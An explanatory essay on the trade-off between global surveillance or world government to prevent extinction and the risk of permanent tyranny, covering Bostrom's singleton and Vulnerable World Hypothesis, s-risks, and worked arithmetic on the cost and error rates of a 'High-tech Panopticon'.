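# Surveillance and Central Control Against Extinction, and the Risk of Lasting Tyranny

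## The two dangers and the words for them

People who study the long-term future of humanity worry about two dangers. One is that people will invent and use a technology capable of killing everyone. The other is that a government will gain control of the whole world, rule it brutally and never lose power. Some proposals for dealing with the first danger could increase the second, because they involve monitoring every person on Earth or placing dangerous technology under a single authority, and a tyrant would want much the same powers.

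If a trained biologist could build a virus in a garage that would kill most of humanity, an authority that meant to stop every such attempt would need sensors to know what goes on in every garage, and officers who could reach any of them before the biologist finished. It would also have to make sure that nobody could switch the system off, since an attacker might try that first. Suppose a group of citizens then decides that the authority has become cruel, and meets in a garage to plan its removal. The authority could detect the meeting with the same sensors and order the same officers to stop it.

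To judge how bad that second scene is and compare it with the virus, we need some terms that writers on the subject use in fairly exact senses.

### Existential catastrophe is wider than extinction

Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Existential risk is broader and includes outcomes that don't require anyone to die. *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), a talk for a conference of effective altruists (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

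The philosopher Toby Ord spelled out what the second half includes. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) wrote that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and he sorted these futures by what survives in them. There may be no humans, humans without civilization or any way to rebuild it, or a civilization that is intact but in a terrible form from which it cannot recover. Ord calls this last case an unrecoverable dystopia.

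So a permanent world tyranny is an existential risk, as is a virus that kills everyone. A person who weighs up a worldwide surveillance system is therefore often comparing one existential risk with another, and cannot settle the matter by saying that survival comes before liberty. If, for illustration, the system removes a 2 percent chance of extinction and adds a 3 percent chance of permanent tyranny, it raises total existential risk. But some of the disasters that surveillance might prevent would kill a great many people and still leave humanity able to recover. In those cases, the comparison is between a recoverable disaster and a possibly unrecoverable one.

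Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that the notion is not completely clear and surveys rival ways of making it precise. One choice is whether to judge a catastrophe *ex post*, by how things turn out, or *ex ante*, by the prospects at the time. This choice matters for tyranny. Suppose a world dictatorship has a 90 percent chance, on the day it takes power, of lasting as long as humanity does, but collapses after eighty years. Ex post, this was not an existential catastrophe, but ex ante it arguably was, because most of the expected value of the future was lost on that first day. If what counts is humanity's potential rather than the expected value of its future, the answer could again be no, since a 10 percent chance of escape leaves the good futures possible. Extinction doesn't raise this problem, but people living under a tyranny can only predict that it is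 permanent, not observe it.

### The singleton

The usual word for an authority like the one in the garage story is *singleton*. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and applied it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

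The term "singleton" is broader than "world government." Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nothing else could thwart its plans. He also allows for singletons with no government at all. Basic values shared by every advanced culture could serve in place of a top agency, as could a universally adopted moral code that required its followers to favor one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within its reach.

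A singleton need not be uniform either. Its inhabitants could pursue conflicting aims, as people do in a liberal democracy, and could set its policy through elected representatives. Every singleton, including a democratic one, can protect its own supremacy, but its ruler need not be permanent. A world republic might put down any attempt to raise a rival army and still let voters dismiss its president. The danger is that the president might turn the powers that protect the republic's supremacy against the voters.

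Singletons interest Bostrom because all of them can solve global coordination problems. States in an arms race may all want it to stop, yet keep building weapons because none of them trusts the rest. An agency above the states could stop it. But Bostrom also warns that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". When a state is badly run, its neighbors may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, foreign inventions filter in, and the sight of a better life across the border may encourage reformers. A bad singleton has no neighbors, so it lacks these outside influences. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside its borders as a safeguard, though this would work only if a later, worse leadership left those societies alone.

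Bostrom also thinks that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed it to suppress every internal challenge. He judges it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind. He bases this partly on a historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation-states and international bodies. That trend is weak evidence about a final step nobody has ever taken, and Bostrom himself notes that widespread cryptography may make strong central control harder to establish.

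The general name for the condition he describes is *lock-in*, in which institutions or values become extremely hard to change. Lock-in is not necessarily bad, since a world constitution that made torture impossible forever would also count. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses a related idea, the "persistent state", which is a condition that lasts for a very long time once the world enters it. (Daniel worked at the Center when it had an earlier name.) Persistent states matter to people who want to influence the far future because they offer an answer to the objection that nobody can foresee the effects of an action a thousand years on. If the world could soon enter a persistent state, these people need to foresee only whether it will, which is still hard but concerns the near term.

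### Totalitarianism and the kinds of dystopia

Most writers picture the bad singleton as totalitarian. An ordinary dictator wants to stay in power and may leave alone people who keep out of politics, whereas totalitarian rulers seek control over all of life, including private life. *Totalitarianism*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' main discussion site, lists the features scholars have identified in such regimes: a radical official ideology, a single party usually led by one man, a monopoly on both persuasion and force, a centrally planned economy, and terror in every sphere of life. It also cites the economist Peter Bernholz's estimate that totalitarian regimes caused more than 125 million deaths in the twentieth century, most of them in the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and communist China.

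A regime of this type that was both global and stable would be one kind of unrecoverable dystopia in Ord's sense. Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias by whether none, some, or most of the people living in them want them. The EA Forum's separate entry on dystopia illustrates each case.

An *undesired* dystopia can persist even though nobody wants it. The blogger Scott Alexander invented a society with two rules to show how. Everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the rules but knows that the first to stop will be killed, as will anyone who refuses to help with the killing. So the shocks continue without a tyrant to enforce them.

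In an *enforced* dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the familiar fictional example, and North Korea is arguably a real, local one.

A *desired* dystopia is terrible or worthless even though most of those who live in it support it. In an example the entry takes from Bostrom, people hand over more and more of their work to digital copies of human minds or to AI programs, until these make up the whole of society. If such minds have no conscious experience, the result is a busy and highly advanced world with nobody in it whose life could go well or badly.

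Worldwide surveillance fits best with the enforced kind, but it could also help sustain the others. Alexander's society works only if people can see who has stopped taking the shocks. A regime that controlled schools and news for several generations might win its subjects' sincere approval, so a free vote in its favor would prove very little.

Whether a world is a dystopia depends partly on one's moral theory. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, might call a world dystopian even if everyone in it lived forever at the level of the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because far more happiness was attainable. By that standard, even a benevolent world authority could be an existential catastrophe if keeping people safe meant that nothing ever improved again. People who give priority to preventing suffering might not consider Bostrom's world without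 consciousness a catastrophe, since nobody suffers there.

### A passing regime, a lasting tyranny and an s-risk

Tyranny and suffering on an astronomical scale differ enormously in size and have different causes, but people arguing about surveillance often treat the second as simply more of the first.

Nazi Germany murdered millions of people, but it lasted only twelve years, and humanity's long-run prospects survived it. A temporary regime of that kind can be among the worst things that have ever happened without being an existential catastrophe. A *lasting tyranny* is totalitarian rule over most or all of the world that persists for centuries or longer. An *s-risk* (s for suffering) is a risk of harm on a still larger scale. Under Daniel's definition, the suffering must be intense and cosmic in extent, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

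Some rough arithmetic shows the gap. Let ten billion people live under a world tyranny for a thousand years, and let every one of those years be miserable:

10¹⁰ people × 10³ years = 10¹³ person-years of misery.

Now let a civilization spread to a million star systems, with ten billion inhabitants in each, and last for a million years:

10⁶ systems × 10¹⁰ people × 10⁶ years = 10²² person-years of life.

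The second number is a billion times the first. If only one life in a million in that civilization were miserable, there would be 10¹⁶ person-years of misery, a thousand times the total under the tyranny. A society in which almost everyone was happy could therefore contain far more suffering than a planet on which everyone was wretched. The inputs are invented, and the sum treats all miserable years as equally bad, but the gap is so wide that the comparison would still hold after large changes to either the inputs or the weighting.

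It is also unclear whether the thousand-year tyranny reaches Daniel's threshold. He counts animal suffering, including that of battery chickens, and animals have lived on Earth for hundreds of millions of years. A thousand years of human misery on one planet may add little to the suffering that has already occurred. To become an s-risk, a tyranny on Earth would have to last vastly longer, spread into space, or create huge numbers of suffering minds, perhaps digital ones. A tyranny might also stifle its subjects without causing them agony, if they are fed but watched and bored.

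Suffering on this scale can also arise without a tyrant. The Center on Long-Term Risk sorts s-risks by cause. *Agential* ones come from beings who intend harm, such as a cruel dictator with advanced technology. *Incidental* ones are side effects of some other large project, such as a civilization running its computations on minds that can suffer, without knowing or caring that they do. *Natural* ones happen without anyone causing them, as the suffering of wild animals does now. Daniel thinks that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the worry. He gives the example of artificial minds that can feel but cannot communicate, whose makers cause them to suffer without noticing. He adds that conflict between powers can produce suffering that neither side wants. There are arguments on both sides about whether one world power would make such outcomes more or less likely.

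An s-risk may not be an existential risk. Daniel asks his audience to imagine a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who believes the happiness outweighs the suffering could think humanity had fulfilled its potential.

This arithmetic does not show that s-risks deserve more attention than extinction or tyranny. Daniel rejects the argument that one should always work on the worst risk, because it also matters how likely a risk is and how much anyone can do about it. He argued in 2017 that s-risks are not much less probable than extinction caused by AI. According to his institute's later guide, the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Both statements can be true if milder s-risks are much more probable than the worst ones, but neither is based on measured frequencies.

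### What the advocates claim

Few writers endorse total surveillance outright. Critics most often have in mind Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which introduces the hypothesis that continued invention will at some point almost certainly devastate civilization unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also writes that its implications "by no means settle" whether more surveillance or a more unified world order would be desirable, since his paper leaves out other weighty considerations.

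He does make a strong conditional claim. If some discovery put mass destruction within anyone's reach, a civilization would need real-time surveillance of the whole world to have a general capacity to cope, and in some scenarios it would need the system in place before the discovery. Most who argue on this side make a similar claim, that there is a reason to build such a system and it should be weighed against the reasons not to. A critic can accept that and still conclude that nobody should build the system, either because the discovery is improbable or because the tyranny is too likely. But the conditional claim still matters in practice, because if the surveillance has to come before the discovery, a government would have to decide whether to build it while still unsure that the danger exists.

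## Why some inventions might demand surveillance or world government

Bostrom explains why anyone would consider global surveillance by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. Humanity has drawn many white balls, which are beneficial, and some gray ones, which do moderate harm or mix good with bad. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. He adds that people can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things.

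### The easy bomb

Bostrom's main example of luck is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb later turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough.

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If he had convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, some of the students and professors forced out of the field would have guessed the reason, and physicists abroad would have worked it out for themselves. The government could then have tried to confiscate the ingredients, but civilization needs metal, and bits of glass would have lain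 around for decades. Nihilists, extortionists and people who wanted to see what would happen would have started destroying cities.

In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors give up glass and electricity. They live with informers and constant police raids, and anyone found with forbidden materials may be executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more. The danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make glass and generators.

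This may sound contrived, but the real bomb also looked absurd to well-informed people. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who had taught physics and chemistry, as saying, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Nielsen also calculated that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The energy required therefore doesn't explain why nuclear weapons are expensive, and before the 1930s nobody could have known whether there was a cheap way to make one.

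### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if people keep developing technology, they will eventually gain powers that make devastation "extremely likely", unless the world moves far enough away from what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

Bostrom defines that condition by three features of today's world. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing and can't make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly disapproves of the act. The world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and states also have very diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom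 he calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

He defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Either would be worse than anything in modern history. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 percent or less.

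But if 15 percent of eight billion people died, almost seven billion would survive, which is far from extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a catastrophe that destroyed the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill all the scattered survivors. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the death of 10 percent of humanity, which one forecasting tournament counted as a catastrophe, would probably not permanently change civilization's course. That is a reasonable guess, but nothing on this scale has happened to the modern world to test it.

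Bostrom deliberately set a low threshold for how severe the danger must be. He wants to know when a danger justifies drastic measures, and he thinks that even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. The low threshold makes sense if the measures would sacrifice privacy or national sovereignty, but less sense if they also carry a chance of permanent dystopia, because a person could accept the whole hypothesis and still expect humanity to recover from the disaster. Bostrom also mentions a stronger version in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, but reasons to believe the ordinary version are not automatically reasons to believe the stronger one.

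### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom sorts possible black balls by who does the damage and why.

"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization with it. A technology that does more damage per attack can be harder to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same work could produce a germ that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom would expect civilization to fall within a few years. States would have to stop every attempt before it succeeded, which would require extremely effective preventive policing backed by surveillance. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a camera. This case would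 also need global governance, because a single state that refused to watch its citizens could expose everyone else to the germ.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors with ordinary motives do the damage. By the mid-1960s each superpower had nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack, and the submarines that carried some of them were especially hard to find, so neither side could hope to disarm the other. In his "safe first strike" example, Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whoever struck first would then have come through fairly well, and mutual fear could have started a war that neither side wanted. Global governance would solve this, for instance through an authority that ordered all states to dismantle their weapons and sent inspectors to check. Domestic surveillance wouldn't, because it does not restrain the state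 that runs it. It might even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little harm for a little gain. In "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and the world is on course to warm by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. Each driver and factory contributes an insignificant amount. The main need is global governance, to stop states from leaving the costly cuts to others. Intensive surveillance isn't necessary, because emissions take time to build up and the authorities can punish polluters afterward.

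The last category, Type-0, covers unforeseen accidents. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment starts a process that turns the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance of this negligible, but calculations can be wrong. The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute.

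Neither policing nor global governance deals directly with such accidents. By definition, even perfectly coordinated decision-makers would judge the technology worth the risk and go ahead. More caution would help if nobody less careful developed the technology later, and a world authority could ensure that. But the authority could also make the fatal mistake itself. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that leaders with strong surveillance powers might be either more or less prone to such foolish decisions.

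### Why not something milder?

As Bostrom words the hypothesis, civilization could also save itself by halting technological development or changing people's motives. His case for surveillance and global governance depends on showing that these alternatives, and several more modest ones, would not give general protection.

He rejects a complete halt to technology. He counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies as technology, so a halt would require stopping nearly all inventive activity. That is hardly realistic, and it would amount to permanent stagnation, itself an existential catastrophe. He favors slowing particular lines of research, such as the search for easier ways to enrich uranium, and speeding up protective technologies. These measures would gain time, but they would not protect against a weapon that keeps its advantage over every possible defense.

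The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks Bostrom gives up on technology policy too soon. He proposes mapping possible technologies and how each depends on others, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people can identify civilization-destroying technologies (Bostrom's "black balls") in advance and avoid developing them. He argues that a driver who knows nothing about engines shouldn't conclude that nobody can repair a car, because a good mechanic has a mental map of the engine.

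But mechanics have seen thousands of engines fail, and nobody has any such experience with inventions that destroy civilizations. Ćirković answers the objection that the map would be too complex to draw mostly by citing famous cases in which people wrongly called something impossible, and he says the burden of proof is on the skeptic. Neither point shows that anyone can draw the map. A good map might also be dangerous to have. Nielsen remarks that knowing the name of some destructive technologies may be almost enough to create them, much as saying a demon's name summons it in folk stories.

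If one person with the right knowledge can destroy civilization, changing people's motives will prevent it only if nobody who wants to do so remains. Even if an attack would take more people, Bostrom thinks that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization if they could, might reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent.

That estimate comes from uncertainty about how powerful the invention would be. Suppose it lets an average person kill at least a million people. Bostrom treats it as roughly equally likely that the number is a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. This is a log-uniform assumption, meaning that each tenfold step gets the same probability. Some invented numbers show what follows. Let 100 members of the residual get hold of the technology, and let 1.2 billion deaths count as devastation.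 Each attacker must then be able to kill 12 million people. The range from one million to eight billion covers 3.90 tenfold steps, and 2.82 of them lie above 12 million, so the chance of devastation is

2.82 / 3.90 ≈ 72 percent.

With 50 attackers, each must be able to kill 24 million, and the chance is

2.52 / 3.90 ≈ 65 percent.

Halving the number of attackers from 100 to 50 leaves about nine-tenths of the risk, because it helps only if 100 people could devastate civilization with the invention and 50 could not. Halving several thousand attackers wouldn't help at all, because those left could still cause devastation with even the weakest weapon in the range. These results depend heavily on the assumption about how many attackers it would take. If experts knew that devastation would take about 80, going from 100 to 50 would remove nearly all the danger.

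Bostrom thinks changing people's motives is more promising when only a few people can do the damage. Laboratories could screen their staff during the first years of a dangerous technique, while only specialists can use it. Friendlier relations between rival nuclear powers, like those between Finland and Sweden, would also help.

Restricting materials works for enriched uranium, but not for glass, metal and batteries, which are everywhere. Censorship fails once somebody else makes the same discovery, and the threat of punishment doesn't stop people who are willing to die. The options Bostrom has left are surveillance and, for dangers that come from states, global governance as well.

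He has shown that none of these milder measures is enough by itself against every kind of black ball, but not that a combination of them would leave an intolerable risk. He recommends starting with partial measures, such as background checks for workers in certain laboratories and better tracking of key equipment. Someone who thinks that the most likely black balls are biological, and that making them will require specialized equipment for a long time to come, could accept almost all of his argument and still support only partial measures.

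### Who would want to do it?

The case for watching everyone depends especially on the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it and cannot be deterred. That would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, but he does not base the one-in-a-million estimate on a count.

The philosopher Émile Torres has done much of the research on such people. In two 2018 papers, Torres tried to catalogue the kinds of individuals and groups that might destroy the world on purpose or by accident, according to the EA Forum post *who shapes global risk*. A catalogue can show that such people exist, but not how common they are.

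Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, separates four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting a global or apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Many dangerous people have only one of these as their ultimate goal, so the size of the residual depends on which disaster is being considered. Someone who wants to bring down industrial society but keep the human species is part of the residual by Bostrom's 15 percent standard, but not if the worry is extinction.

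Surveys don't settle the number either. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on dark personality traits, reports that more than 16 percent of over 37,000 respondents in one study agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if they had to suffer too. But wanting some people to suffer is very different from wanting to kill millions of strangers, and agreeing with a survey statement is easier than building a weapon.

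It also matters who holds the weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) asks readers to choose between a world where nearly everyone has access to many world-destroying weapons and one where a quarter of the population has access to a single such weapon. The world with one weapon no longer seems safer if its inhabitants include a few fanatics and everyone in the heavily armed world is peaceable.

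Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, combines weapons and motives in a simple model. Let E be the number of people or groups who have the means to end civilization, and P the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. If they act independently and the first use is always fatal, the chance that civilization survives for y years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y),

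and the median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P) years. With a million capable people and a yearly chance of one in a billion for each, the median is 700 years.

Sotos, a physician, had some basis for estimating E. He found that more than 1.5 million people had written scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and that nearly 180,000 of them had written at least five. He concedes that far fewer engineer organisms. He had no comparable basis for estimating P, and the answer depends heavily on it. If P were one in a million per year instead of one in a billion, the median would fall from 700 years to about eight months.

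In this model, halving P doubles the median survival time. This is compatible with Bostrom's expectation of only a 5 or 10 percent benefit from halving the residual, because Bostrom asks whether enough attackers exist to devastate civilization at all, while Sotos assumes that one is enough and asks how long it will be before somebody acts. If a good defense is a century away, doubling the time before an attack could determine whether the defense arrives first.

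Ćirković suggests that the remedy could create more attackers. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, and he fears a vicious circle. More surveillance would make society more repressive, repression would produce more people who want to destroy it, and their existence would seem to justify still more surveillance.

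The mechanism is believable, but Ćirković supports it mainly with the novel and with scholars' general remarks about the nihilism of totalitarian movements, not with data on what radicalized actual terrorists. Even in the novel, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire won over by radical ecology. By the same log-uniform reasoning, if halving the residual lowers the risk only slightly, doubling it raises the risk only slightly. The effect would matter most if surveillance were harsh enough to make enemies but not thorough enough to catch them all.

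### Defenses, and whether anyone can test the idea

The hypothesis would be less worrying if defenses kept pace with weapons. Sotos doubts that they will, at least in biology. There may be a vast number of possible attacks, each needing its own defense. Unless people can be vaccinated beforehand, doctors would have to detect a new germ, develop a remedy, and make and deliver perhaps billions of doses before the disease took hold. Governments would also have to make the right decisions in time. These are good reasons to expect defenses to lag, but he has not measured how often they do or by how much.

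Nielsen points out that circumstances help determine how dangerous an invention is. Whether a molecule causes a pandemic depends partly on which antibodies people's immune systems can make, and fire is much less of a threat in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade. This is a weakness of the urn metaphor, in which a ball's color is fixed before anyone draws it. A germ that would be a black ball today might be a gray one in a world with excellent air filters and rapid vaccines. Bostrom allows for this when he says vulnerabilities can open and close.

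Nielsen contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", roughly the claim that such near-inevitable ruin is not at all likely, even if the world remains semi-anarchic. He thinks experiments can't decide between the two in the usual way, because both concern all possible future technologies. Even if someone invented a cheap device that could kill everyone, that would not prove the invention had been near-inevitable.

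It is also not very reassuring that nature has never produced such a thing by accident. Random processes produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a scientist who understands the principles can go straight to the dangerous ones.

Nielsen imagines a planet whose atmosphere is carbon dioxide and whose sand is grains of magnesium with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium burns hot enough to draw oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Once chemists there understood this, anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the planet's surface alight. The story shows that the inhabitants of a vulnerable world could feel perfectly safe for reasons that seemed sound to them. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry, and the story doesn't show that the Earth has a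 similar danger. People therefore have to judge the hypothesis by its plausibility, and thoughtful people will reach very different probabilities.

### What Bostrom concludes

In *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell*, Bostrom said that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and that surveillance and global governance carried "massive risks". In the paper he calls his argument a *pro tanto* reason for strengthening both, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He discusses their dangers only briefly because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are minor.

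The hypothesis gives a reason for only certain powers. It supports policing that can stop acts almost everybody strongly opposes, such as releasing a plague, but gives a government no grounds for suppressing unpopular opinions. It also supports global governance that can settle disputes that would otherwise devastate civilization. It does not require that whoever holds these powers gained them legitimately. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a protective scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. The case for a democratic protector therefore has to rest on other arguments.

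## How preventive surveillance of everyone would work

To stop attackers whom no punishment deters, the authorities would have to intervene while the attackers were still preparing. Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" is a sketch of how they might do this. It is named after a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century, in which a guard could watch any inmate at any moment.

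### From the tag to the arrest

In Bostrom's sketch, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. It has cameras and microphones pointing in many directions, and it continuously sends encrypted video and sound to remote computers. Software there uses hand movements, nearby objects and other clues to work out in real time what the wearer is doing. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can do its job, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles.

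If the software finds something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a huge office complex that never closes. A "freedom officer" there watches and listens, and can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view. For example, someone mixing chemicals might hold up the bottles to show that they are making soap. An officer who still has doubts can send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. The police arrest only the few who carry on after repeated warnings. Other people and other software watch the officers for abuse. The system also blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigator needs them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways such a system could be used.

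Encrypting messages wouldn't help a plotter much, because the cameras would see the words on the screen as he typed them.

The software, the officer and the drone together have to act faster than the attacker. If the software needs ten seconds to raise an alarm, the officer two minutes to judge it, and the drone ten minutes to arrive, that is quick enough to stop someone who must grow a virus for three weeks, but far too slow for the easy bomb when the only incriminating step is connecting the battery. Bostrom accepts that success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the steps are, and whether they differ from things people should remain free to do. Still, he thought in 2019 that a state making full use of existing technology could probably deal with "a considerable chunk" of the dangers from individuals, though he didn't say how large a chunk.

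### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the authorities could monitor the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. With today's population, the bill would be

$140 × 8.2 billion people ≈ $1.15 trillion a year.

The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* gives world output in 2025 as $118.4 trillion at market exchange rates. Monitoring everyone would cost 0.97 percent of that, so Bostrom's claim that it would cost less than 1 percent is now barely true. It wasn't true when he made it in 2019. The World Bank figure for that year is $88.5 trillion, and monitoring the 7.7 billion people then alive would have cost about 1.2 percent of it.

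The break-even point is a world income of $14,000 per head. According to StatisticsTimes' *Gross World Product per capita* (2025), which uses International Monetary Fund data, the world was slightly below that in 2024, at $13,920, and above it in 2025, at $14,554. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, the 2025 figure is about $25,955 per head, and surveillance would cost 0.54 percent of it. By this measure the claim already held in 2019. But a cost in actual dollars should be compared with GDP in actual dollars, especially if much of the money goes on cameras and computer chips that sell at world prices.

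A world average also doesn't show which countries could pay. In a country that produces $1,000 per person, $140 is 14 percent of output, so richer countries would have to cover most of the cost there or leave those people unmonitored.

Bostrom assumes the figure of $140 per person rather than calculating it from the price of parts and wages. He expects the system to recover its cost by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes and much of the spending on courts and prisons. That might happen, but it depends on the system working as intended, and the price per person is not evidence of its accuracy.

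### Eight misses and 820,000 false alarms

If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the world has 8,200 plotters. Suppose each of them makes one attempt in a given year, and the system stops 99.9 percent of attempts, which would be a remarkable performance for any police force. The number that get through is

8,200 × 0.001 ≈ 8.

Whether the world can bear eight attacks depends on the weapon. If each one destroyed a city and killed ten million people, 80 million would die. That would be horrific, but it is about 1 percent of humanity, far below Bostrom's 15 percent threshold for devastation. If it happened every year, the toll would pass 15 percent in about fifteen years. The same system would give almost no protection against a germ that can kill billions from a single release, because one miss would be enough. If the system's chance of missing each plotter is independent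 of the others, its chance of stopping all 8,200 is 0.999 to the power of 8,200, or about 0.03 percent.

To keep the chance of any miss in a year down to 1 percent, the miss rate m for each attempt must satisfy

1 − (1 − m)^8,200 = 0.01,

which gives m ≈ 1.2 in a million. The system would have to miss about 800 times less often than one that stops 99.9 percent of attempts. And if new plotters appeared each year, a yearly risk of 1 percent would still add up to a 63 percent chance of at least one miss in a century.

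Even checking whether a system was this good would be hard. Testers could stage realistic plots and see whether the officers caught them, but to be 95 percent confident that the miss rate was below 1.2 in a million, they would need about 2.5 million staged plots without a single miss. Misses also may not be independent. If someone posted a way to fool the software online, or if the power failed across a continent, many plotters could get through at once.

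The innocent present the opposite difficulty, because there are so many of them. If only one person in 10,000 suffers a false alarm in a year, the total is

8.2 billion × 1/10,000 = 820,000.

That is about 100 innocent people for every plotter, so anyone the system flagged would still have only about a 1 percent chance of being guilty. Even this error rate would be extremely hard to achieve. If the software made one judgment a minute while a person was awake, the software and the officers together could make only one false accusation in every 3.5 billion judgments.

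The authorities could catch more plotters by raising the alarm on weaker evidence, but they would then flag more innocent people. Suppose the software gives everyone a suspicion score, and the scores of plotters and of innocent people form two bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart to produce the figures above, with one plotter in 1,000 escaping and one innocent person in 10,000 flagged. To cut the miss rate to 1.2 in a million with the same software, the authorities would have to lower the alarm threshold until it flagged about 1.8 percent of innocent people. That is 147 million people a year, or roughly 18,000 for each plotter. The trade-off would remain at any threshold, even if real scores didn't form bell curves, though better sensors would reduce it by moving the curves apart.

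The effect of a false alarm on an innocent person matters as much as how often false alarms happen. In Bostrom's sketch, a false alarm usually leads to a short conversation, but the consequences can be much worse. *From keeping records to keeping watch*, an article from the Institute of Current World Affairs, recounts how police with guns drawn surrounded a teenager named Taki Allen outside his Baltimore high school in October 2025 and ordered him to the ground after surveillance software mistook his snack for a gun.

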